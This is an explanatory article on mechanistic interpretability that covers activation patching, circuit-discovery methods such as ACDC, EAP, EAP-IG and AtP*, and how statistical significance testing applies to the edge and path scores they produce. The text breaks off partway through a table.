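# Statistical significance testing for circuits found by activation patching

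## What is a circuit, and what does activation patching measure?

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a particular behaviour. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into steps a person can follow. Most work on circuits concerns language models, which take in a text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The main experimental tool is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces some of its internal values, or activations, with values from a run on another prompt, and measures how the prediction changes. Researchers use many such measurements to decide which connections to include in the circuit. The measurements vary from prompt to prompt, and even a small model has tens of thousands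 of connections to measure, so researchers face the ordinary statistical problem of distinguishing effects from noise.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The model then converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

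Each attention head and MLP layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and that the heads within a layer contribute independently of each other. Because the input to a late component is a sum, a researcher can change only the term that came from one earlier component.

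A model can be drawn as a computational graph. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines the nodes as the attention heads and MLP layers, plus nodes for the input and the output logits. An edge connects the output of one node to the input of a later one. The graph can also be finer, with a node for each neuron or each token position, or coarser.

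Because all information passes through the shared total, each node has an edge to every node after it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers still use as their standard test model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 156 components. A head takes three inputs: a query and a key, which determine the positions it draws on, and a value, which determines what it copies from them. Counting each input separately gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output. The total is 32,491, the figure reported in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

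A path is a chain of edges. In GPT-2 small, MLP layer 10 can influence the output directly or through MLP layer 11, and a researcher can patch either path while leaving the other intact. A circuit is a subset of the edges that connects the input to the output, and its complement is the remaining edges. Some definitions also require the circuit to be the smallest one that performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically don't claim this and test only whether the circuit they found is sufficient to perform it.

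### One patching experiment

The most studied behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt, taken from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the sensible next word is "Mary". Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model favours the right name. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

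The experiment needs a second, corrupted prompt that resembles the clean one but lacks the feature under study. One common choice replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". Neither Mary nor John is then repeated, so little in the prompt favors Mary over John. The experiment consists of three runs, described below with numbers invented for illustration.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt. It gives "Mary" a logit of 16.0 and "John" 12.5, a logit difference of 3.5.
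2. In the corrupted run, it processes the "Sally" prompt, and the researcher stores every activation. The logits for "Mary" and "John" are 14.1 and 14.0, a difference of 0.1.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, with one edge altered.

Suppose the edge runs from head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) to the query of head 9.9. Wang and colleagues place both heads in their IOI circuit. Head 9.9 copies a name to the output, and 8.6 steers 9.9 away from the name that occurs twice. The researcher replaces the clean output of 8.6 with its stored corrupted output in the sum that forms the query input of 9.9. Every other component still receives the clean output of 8.6. The model then computes head 9.9 and everything after it as usual, and the logit difference is 2.9.

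The effect of the edge on this prompt is the patched result minus the clean one, 2.9 − 3.5 = −0.6. Corrupting one edge out of 32,491 has removed a little under a fifth of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), whose *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats circuits as statistical estimates, write the score of an edge *e* in the same form:

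S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e at its value on x′) − Y(x, with e at its value on x)

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, and Y is the output measure. The formula comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, where this quantity is called the natural indirect effect. It is the part of an input's influence that passes through one chosen intermediary.

The formula compares two prompts, so the score measures only the effect of the differences between them. Both IOI prompts describe a shop and a gift, and both call for a name at the end. An edge that carries only this shared information has nearly the same value in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds the components that process the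 person but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country.

The procedure is also slow. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that it takes one forward pass per edge, and this must be repeated for every prompt. A full sweep of GPT-2 small over 1,000 prompts would need more than 32 million forward passes, so most current methods estimate edge scores from gradients instead.

### Breaking a clean run, repairing a corrupted one

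The experiment above put a corrupted value into a clean run, which researchers call noising. The reverse, denoising, puts a clean value into a corrupted run and checks whether the right answer comes back. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, so the two measure different quantities.

Suppose two components, A and B, both feed a third, C. If C needs both, noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Denoising misses both, because restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising misses both, because corrupting one has no effect while the other still works, and denoising finds both, because restoring either one is enough.

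Some components in real models have substitutes. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name in IOI, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before began copying the name instead. A small effect under noising can therefore mean either that a component is unimportant or that it has a substitute.

Denoising can also mislead, because a late component's clean value already contains the results of everything upstream of it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head that brings "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's clean value repairs the answer, so a researcher who stopped there would leave the head out of the circuit.

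Noising is one form of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the contribution with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. Noising, which replaces it with the value from a corrupted prompt, is also called resample ablation. Other methods add random noise to the token vectors instead of using a second prompt.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and later components may rely on their inputs having their usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who and keeps the grammar. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer values from another prompt, citing the argument that zeros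 and averages push the model into states it would never reach on its own. The choice of replacement value can change which circuit is found.

### Faithfulness

Scores for single edges do not settle whether a whole circuit works. For that, researchers run the circuit alone: they give the model the clean prompt, let the edges in the circuit carry whatever the current run computes, and patch all other edges with their values from the corrupted run. Faithfulness is how closely the result reproduces the full model's behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compute it as

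faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the score of the circuit running alone, b the score of the full model on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted prompts. With the invented numbers from above, b is 3.5 and b′ is 0.1. A circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.1 has a faithfulness of 3.0/3.4, or 0.88. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the corrupted baseline, and 1 means that it matches the model on this measure. Values above 1 can occur, since some heads push against the correct answer and a circuit without them may outperform the model. In their own experiments Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov look for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

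Other definitions of faithfulness are in use, and in some of them a lower number means a better circuit. Wang and colleagues measure the gap between the model's average logit difference and the circuit's. Their circuit's gap was 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. They also tried a smaller, naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the answer, and its gap was 0.1. The circuit they considered less complete was therefore more faithful, which is evidence against relying on faithfulness alone to pick out the right circuit. If a model contains two duplicate mechanisms, either one can score perfectly without the other.

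Much of this research uses two other tasks alongside IOI: Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. In Greater-Than, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701. In subject-verb agreement, the model must follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are", and the corrupted prompt replaces "keys" with "key". Many of the test sentences come from the data in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* by Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021).

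Greater-Than also tests both a circuit and its complement. It measures the total probability of valid end years for a war minus that of invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7%, and the circuit alone scored 72.7%. When Hanna, Liu and Variengien instead corrupted the circuit and left everything else clean, the score dropped to −36.6%, which means the model put more probability on end years before the war began than on valid ones.

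### One edge on many prompts

So far, we have scored an edge using one pair of prompts. Patching the same edge on a hundred IOI prompt pairs gives a hundred different scores. Méloux and colleagues stress that an edge's importance is a random variable that depends on which clean and corrupted prompts the researcher happened to draw. Researchers usually want the average over all prompts of the same kind, which they have to estimate from a sample.

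Suppose patching a weak edge lowers the logit difference by 0.06 on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts (these numbers are also invented). A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the edge has no average effect. The standard error of the average is 0.30/√100 = 0.03, so the observed average is two standard errors from zero. If the null hypothesis were true, an average at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur about 4.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.046. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant when the p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05.

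The test can find an effect for an edge that has none (a false positive) or miss an effect that exists (a false negative). With a cut-off of 0.05, 5% of edges with no effect produce false positives. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the true average drop is 0.06, the test has a power of about 52% with 100 prompts and 17% with 25. It needs nearly 200 prompts to reach 80%, a conventional target.

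Power matters most when a study finds no effect, because the test may have missed a small one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits extracted using words of a certain frequency work better on words of that frequency than on others. They found no reliable evidence of this. They also report, as few circuit papers do, the smallest accuracy advantage that their test had 80% power to detect, which was 0.013 to 0.026 depending on the model.

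A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test hold, so it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* by Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) lists this misreading first. For an edge score, one of the test's assumptions is that the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest, but Wang and colleagues generated all of theirs from 15 templates (fixed sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects). Another is that the edge was not selected because its score looked large, but circuit discovery selects edges for that reason.

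A statistically significant effect can also be unimportant. With 10,000 prompts and the same spread, an average drop of 0.006 would pass the test just as the drop of 0.06 did with 100. Templates make it easy to generate more prompts, and the MIB benchmark has 40,000 for IOI alone, so a researcher can make nearly any nonzero effect significant.

Instead of comparing a candidate with zero, a test can compare it with a reference distribution, such as the faithfulness of many randomly drawn circuits. Shi and colleagues give the example of a null hypothesis that the candidate is less faithful than 90% of random circuits. Rejecting it would show only that the candidate is more faithful than about 10% of them or more, which is a weak result. A stricter null hypothesis would be that the candidate is more faithful than fewer than 90% of them. The test's strictness also depends on how the researcher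 draws the random circuits.

ACDC, an automated circuit discovery method by Conmy and colleagues, starts from the model's full graph, works backwards from the output, and deletes every edge whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. On the Greater-Than task, it kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The result is a single list that doesn't show which of the 68 edges ACDC would keep on a new set of prompts. Researchers have tended to treat such lists as the circuit for a task, and Méloux and colleagues observe that they seldom come with uncertainty estimates.

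The method in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) bootstraps each edge score by recomputing it on datasets drawn with replacement from the original one, and keeps an edge only if a confidence interval around its score clears a threshold. But the formula makes that interval narrower with every extra resample, however few prompts there are, so it understates the uncertainty that comes from the prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the circuit can change when a researcher draws new prompts from the same source or rephrases the old ones, and that a circuit's quality varies sharply from one prompt to the next.

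## How do edge-level methods decide which edges belong to a circuit?

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) divides circuit discovery into scoring, which gives every edge a number for its importance, and selection, which uses those numbers to choose a subset of edges. Papers often present a scoring formula and a selection rule under one name, which makes the two easy to confuse, but the same scores can produce very different circuits under different selection rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, sorts the methods into three families: those that intervene on the model, those that estimate the result of an intervention from gradients, and those that find the circuit by optimisation.

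### Exact patching and ACDC

The most direct way to score an edge is to average its patching effect over prompts. This takes one forward pass per edge per prompt, which restricts it to small models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ran it on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation and found that it required too much compute for GPT-2 small.

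Exact patching can also miss both of two edges that substitute for each other, even with more computing power, because it corrupts one edge at a time while all the others stay clean.

ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, leaves each removal in place before testing the next edge. Working back from the output, it patches one edge at a time with its corrupted value and measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

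KL(full model, H without the edge) − KL(full model, H) < τ

where H is the graph that remains at that point and τ is the threshold. It then tests the next edge on the smaller H.

ACDC decides whether to keep each edge as soon as it scores it, so an edge's score depends on which edges have already been removed. Suppose A and B both send C the same information, and C needs it from only one of them. If ACDC tests the edge from A first, it finds no effect and removes that edge. Removing the edge from B would then break the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it. Testing the edges in the opposite order would reverse the result. Keeping one edge is better than losing both, but the choice between them is arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of a node's inputs affected their results.

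ACDC still requires many forward passes because it tests each edge once. Syed and colleagues write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but that looks like an overstatement given one test per edge.

### Estimating scores from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced, replaces the patching experiment with a linear estimate. A gradient is the rate at which the output Y changes as an activation starts to move away from its current value. Multiplying that rate by the distance the activation would travel gives an estimate of the total change. For an edge from node u to node v,

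EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂Y/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient comes from the clean run. Both factors are vectors, and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.

The formula's first factor depends only on u and its second only on v, so 157 activation differences and 445 gradients are enough to compute all 32,491 edge scores in GPT-2 small. Computing these differences and gradients for a prompt pair takes one clean forward pass, one corrupted forward pass and one backward pass.

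EAP estimates the patching effect poorly. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact scores (R² = 0.27), and EAP appeared to overstate effects about twofold, based on the fitted line. On two of three tasks, EAP was still better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to recovery depending more on how the edges are ranked than on how accurate their scores are.

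Recovering a known circuit's parts is a weak test. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit, ran it alone, and found that its faithfulness was 0%.

Saturation can make EAP scores inaccurate. In an invented example, suppose the logit difference depends on an edge's activation z through an S-shaped curve, Y = 4/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is steep around zero and almost flat above 5. Let z be 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Exact patching moves Y from 3.99 to 2.00, an effect of −1.99. The gradient at z = 6 is only about 0.01, so the EAP score is −6 × 0.01, or −0.06. EAP therefore ranks the edge as unimportant, even though patching it halves the logit difference, because the score uses only the gradient at the clean activation, where the curve is almost flat.

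EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter to a network.

| Value of z | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of Y | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The average gradient is 0.23, and multiplying it by −6 gives a score of −1.39. That is still off by about a third, but it is now large enough to show clearly that the edge is important. With 50 steps, the score would be −1.93.

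For simplicity, the example moves the activation directly. EAP-IG instead blends the token vectors of the two prompts, then runs the model and computes the gradients for each blend, so five steps take about five times as long as EAP. Another version blends the activations inside the model, one layer at a time, and its running time grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps. Benchmarks list the first version as EAP-IG-inputs and the second as EAP-IG-activations.

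Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the output measure, because the gradients at the blended prompts are generally nonzero. EAP uses only the gradients at the clean prompt, where the model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, so every gradient and every edge score is zero.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The gap was widest on subject-verb agreement, where EAP gave a low score to an edge the behaviour depends on, the one from the token vectors to the first MLP layer. EAP's circuits for this task had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. But on IOI, with faithfulness measured by logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. The intermediate points may matter less than the theory suggests, because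 a simpler score that averages only the clean and corrupted gradients did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

### What gradient scores miss

Researchers can measure these errors directly in small models trained to contain a known circuit. On 16 such models from the InterpBench collection, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that missed edges made up 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's. The rest were wrongly included edges, which are easier to correct because a researcher can patch each high-scoring edge exactly and drop the ones that fail. Finding missed edges would require patching all the lower-scoring edges as well.

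*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for nodes and traces the misses of attribution patching (AtP), the node version of EAP, to two causes.

The first problem is saturation in attention. A head's attention weights come from a function that, like the curve above, flattens out when one position takes nearly all the weight. To fix this, the method recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses gradients only to estimate how the change in weights affects the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

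The other cause is cancellation. A node can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. GradDrop addresses this by computing the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and then averaging the absolute values. When the layer that carries the indirect effect is dropped, the estimate rises to 1.00 and the node is no longer missed. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer. It helps less when the scores cover many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to a pair.

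The two fixes together make up AtP\*. Since they cannot guarantee that nothing is missing, Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check on the nodes that AtP\* ranks low:

1. Set aside the highest-ranked nodes (1,024 in their experiments).
2. Draw a random set of nodes, giving each a small chance of inclusion, such as 1% or 3%. Patch the whole set at once on a random prompt pair and record the effect. Repeat many times.
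3. For each low-ranked node, take the average effect of the sets that contain it and subtract the average effect of the sets that don't. If effects simply add up, the difference estimates the node's own effect.
4. Test the null hypothesis that the node's true effect is at least θ in size, using a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. The test statistic is θ minus the absolute difference, divided by the standard error.
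5. Take the largest p-value among all the low-ranked nodes, and find the smallest θ for which it falls below the chosen level.

Suppose the estimate for one node is 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010. At the 1% level, the test can reject any effect of 0.043 or more. If no other low-ranked node has a higher bound, the researcher can state with 99% confidence that AtP\* has missed nothing larger than 0.043. (An appendix to the paper has "largest" where step 5 has "smallest". This must be a slip, since every larger θ would pass as well.)

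The null hypothesis is that the method missed something, which is the reverse of the usual null. Failing to reject it because of low power therefore doesn't count as evidence that nothing is missing. The upper bound on missed effects is high for a small sample and falls as the sample grows. A weakness of the test is that it assumes effects add up. Two nodes that substitute for each other have little effect unless a random set contains both, which happens on average once in 10,000 draws at an inclusion rate of 1%. The t-test also assumes roughly normal data, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap may be more reliable. They describe how to extend the scoring method to edges, but their experiments cover only nodes.

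### From edges to paths

Patching an edge changes everything downstream of it, so an edge score combines all the paths that run through the edge. Path patching separates them. Wang and colleagues introduced it to measure one attention head's direct effect on another. They set the sending head to its corrupted value, froze all other heads at their clean values, recorded the receiving head's new activation, and inserted that activation into a final clean run. They did not freeze the MLP layers, so this "direct" effect includes paths through them.

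Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the idea to any set of paths. Their procedure rewrites the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the running total, the result is

Y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each of the four paths has its own copy of x. If we set x₃ to the corrupted prompt and the other three copies to the clean prompt, we corrupt only the path through both layers.

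A third layer would make eight paths, because a path can go through each layer or skip it. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the depth, but the number of paths grows exponentially. In GPT-2 small, a path can skip a layer's attention heads or enter any of the 12 heads through any of three inputs, which makes 37 options. It can then go through the MLP layer or skip it, which doubles the options to 74. Over 12 layers, the model's 32,491 edges form 74¹² paths, or about 2.7 × 10²², which is too many to score.

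Researchers use path patching mainly to test a proposed set of paths. They corrupt every path outside the set and measure how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction in a two-layer model. In induction, if "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text, the model predicts "athan" after another "N". In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and a head in the second layer uses the mark to find the earlier match and copy what followed. The paths in that explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect of the second-layer heads. Adding paths for other first-layer heads, for longer matches and for a general tendency to repeat earlier words raised the figure to 73.5%.

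Like faithfulness, this figure cannot show that the chosen paths are complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that determine a behaviour by majority vote, where any set containing a majority gets a perfect result.

### Learned masks and token positions

Edge pruning searches for the whole circuit at once. Instead of treating each edge as either in or out, it gives the edge a dial, or mask, between 0 and 1:

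value on the edge = mask × current value + (1 − mask) × corrupted value

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective rewards predictions close to the full model's and penalises open edges. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Because the masks change together, the method can keep one of two interchangeable edges instead of removing both. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite results in which edge pruning matched the faithfulness of ACDC and EAP circuits in GPT-2 with less than half the edges. It needs more compute on small datasets, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which introduced the method, used 32 H100 GPUs for a model with 13 billion parameters. A mask value is also harder to interpret than a patching effect, because it depends on the size of the penalty and isn't measured in units of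 the logit difference.

All these methods usually give an edge one score for the entire prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extends EAP to score edges separately by token position. If an edge raises the logit difference by 0.4 at the second name and lowers it by 0.4 at the last word, a score summed over the prompt is zero, while the separate scores show both effects. To line up positions across prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues use a schema that groups tokens with the same role, such as "first name" or "object". They report circuits with a better balance of size and faithfulness. However, scoring by position produces more candidates. Even with just one score per edge at each position, a 15-token prompt gives GPT-2 small nearly half a million scores.

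### From scores to a circuit

The simplest rule, top-k, keeps the k edges with the highest scores. Another keeps every edge whose score is above a threshold. Both usually ignore the sign of the score, so the circuit can include edges that work against the right answer. A researcher who only wants a circuit that performs well can instead select only from edges with positive scores.

Neither rule checks that the chosen edges connect. Consider a graph with two intermediate nodes, A and B, and four edges with these invented scores:

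| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| input → A | 0.9 |
| B → output | 0.5 |
| input → B | 0.4 |
| A → output | 0.1 |

Top-k with k = 2 picks input → A and B → output. A cannot affect the output because it has no selected outgoing edge, and B receives only corrupted information because it has no selected incoming edge. Hanna and colleagues repeatedly remove nodes that have no parent or no child, along with their edges, until no such nodes remain. Here that removes both edges and leaves an empty circuit.

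Their alternative is a greedy search that starts with only the output node and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a node already in the circuit. In the example, it adds B → output and then input → B, which form a complete path. Greedy search never leaves a node without a child, although it can leave one without a parent. It also skips the highest-scoring edge in the graph, because it can reach A only through an edge with a score of 0.1. According to Hanna and colleagues, finding the best connected circuit exactly is probably intractable for large graphs, though one later method attempts it with integer programming.

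Removing disconnected nodes can shrink a circuit a lot. On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits with a nominal 100 or 200 edges lost all of them, and one with a nominal 1,000 edges kept 807. The EAP-IG circuit of the same nominal size kept 916. Whether an edge stays in a circuit thus depends on its neighbours' scores as well as its own.

### How the methods rank on MIB

MIB compares scoring methods without choosing a single cut-off. It uses each method's scores to build circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and plots faithfulness against size. Mueller and colleagues derive two measures from this curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. Circuits that outperform the full model improve CPR but worsen CMD.

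The table gives CMD for some of the methods. The results come from Mueller and colleagues and from the 2025 shared task that Arad and colleagues describe. The science questions are grade-school level, and a dash means there is no result.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Science questions (easy), Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
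| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Ensemble of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Bootstrap filter and integer programming | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both measures. Surprisingly, exact patching did far worse on Qwen-2.5 than EAP and EAP-IG, which approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they had to run exact patching on too few examples, and because testing edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of corrupting many together. In the shared task, the ensemble had the highest CPR of any method on the three model and task combinations where it ran. The bootstrap entry achieved especially good CMD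 scores, largely by changing the selection rule. A method that scores whole paths reached a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but a worse 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

EAP-IG remains the usual choice despite new work in 2026. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library with several discovery methods, recommends it as the default. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports comparable results from a different approach, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds that another rule for passing credit backwards through the network can replace the gradients. The most interesting challenge comes from *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), whose method, JuntaLearner, takes interactions between components into account. Its CMD averaged about 0.24 over 12 combinations of model and task, against 0.92 for a rival method, MAttr. MAttr had a higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full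 model. The test used circuits made of whole nodes and MIB's public data, so its figures cannot be ranked with those in the table.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because the scores have no confidence intervals and the multiple-choice test has only 50 questions. The area also counts every percentage point of circuit size equally. Circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the range Hanna and colleagues aim for, therefore make up only 2% of the total, so a method can rank high on MIB even if it is poor at finding small circuits.

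### Why a cut-off is not a significance level

MIB can average over circuit sizes, but a researcher who wants to study a single circuit has to choose a size. They do this by setting τ in ACDC, k in top-k selection, or the penalty on open edges in edge pruning. Mueller and colleagues call the score threshold a hyperparameter, meaning that the user chooses it. The threshold controls how large the circuit is, whereas a significance level of 0.05 controls the probability of including an edge that has no effect.

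A top-k rule always returns k edges, whatever the data. If k is 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small, the rule selects about 325 edges even when every score is noise. MIB's random baseline works this way.

A fixed threshold excludes small scores but doesn't account for how precisely they were measured. If the threshold is an average effect of 0.06 in either direction, an edge whose true average effect is zero will pass by chance about 0.3% of the time when the standard error of its average is 0.02, 4.6% when it is 0.03, and 32% when it is 0.06. The same threshold therefore amounts to different significance levels for edges with different standard errors, and adding prompts changes all of these levels.

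Some scores do not estimate the average effect. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimate on each prompt pair before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different prompts cannot cancel. This is reasonable if the aim is to miss nothing, but it can rank an edge with no average effect above one with a consistent effect. For example, if an edge's effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.30, its average absolute effect is 0.24. That is four times the score of an edge that lowers the logit difference by exactly 0.06 on every prompt.

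ACDC's threshold is even harder to translate into a probability. ACDC compares it with a change in KL divergence, averaged over the prompts and measured in a graph that earlier deletions have altered. A different sample of prompts could change an early deletion, which would then change the comparison that decides every later edge.

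## What would it mean for an edge or a path to be statistically significant?

A trained language model is deterministic, so patching the same edge on the same two prompts gives the same score every time. The only randomness comes from the choice of prompts, so an edge is statistically significant if its average effect is larger than that randomness alone could easily produce.

### The population effect

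Méloux and colleagues define the quantity that circuit discovery tries to estimate as an expected value:

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)], over pairs (x, x′) from D

S is the patching score of edge e on one pair of prompts, and D is the distribution of clean and corrupted prompt pairs that represents the behaviour. The edge's population effect is the expected value of S over D. Researchers usually estimate it with the sample mean, which is the average score over the n pairs they patched.

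D covers the corrupted prompts as well as the clean ones. In the IOI sentence about Mary and John, replacing the second "John" with "Sally" would give the edge a different score than replacing it with "Peter". A researcher can separate this source of variation by fixing one clean prompt and averaging over many corrupted ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this to find which paths matter for a particular text.

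Researchers choose D, usually by writing a program that generates prompts. If D is small enough, they can patch every pair in it. Kramár and colleagues use a reduced version of IOI with six names, which has only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 prompt pairs. The average over all 120 is the population effect, with no sampling error, so a p-value would make sense only if the pairs were treated as a sample from some larger set of sentences. A p-value for the effect on D also doesn't apply to prompts outside D. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a path may contribute little only because of some property of the tested prompts.

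An edge can also affect every prompt and still have a population effect of zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of prompting a model to say which of two animals is bigger. Some parts of the model may store facts about animals, while others just make common words more likely. If half the prompts say "smaller" instead of "bigger", the bias towards common words helps on one half and hurts on the other, so its effect averages to zero. This cancellation is useful to a researcher looking for animal facts, but it hides components from anyone who wants the full mechanism.

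### The elementary test

The simplest test of an edge has four steps.

1. Draw n prompt pairs from D.
2. Patch the edge on each pair and record the change in the logit difference.
3. Compute the mean of the n changes and their standard deviation, s.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error, s/√n. The result is the t statistic, and the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom turns it into a p-value.

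This is a one-sample t-test. The test of a path is the same, except that in step 2 the researcher corrupts only that path's copy of the input.

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. Substituting it into step 4 gives, ignoring the sign,

t = √n / CV

With 100 prompts and a coefficient of 2, t = 10/2 = 5, far above the value of about 2 that a 5% test requires. The table shows how the result varies with the sample's coefficient.

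| CV | t with 100 prompts | Prompts needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
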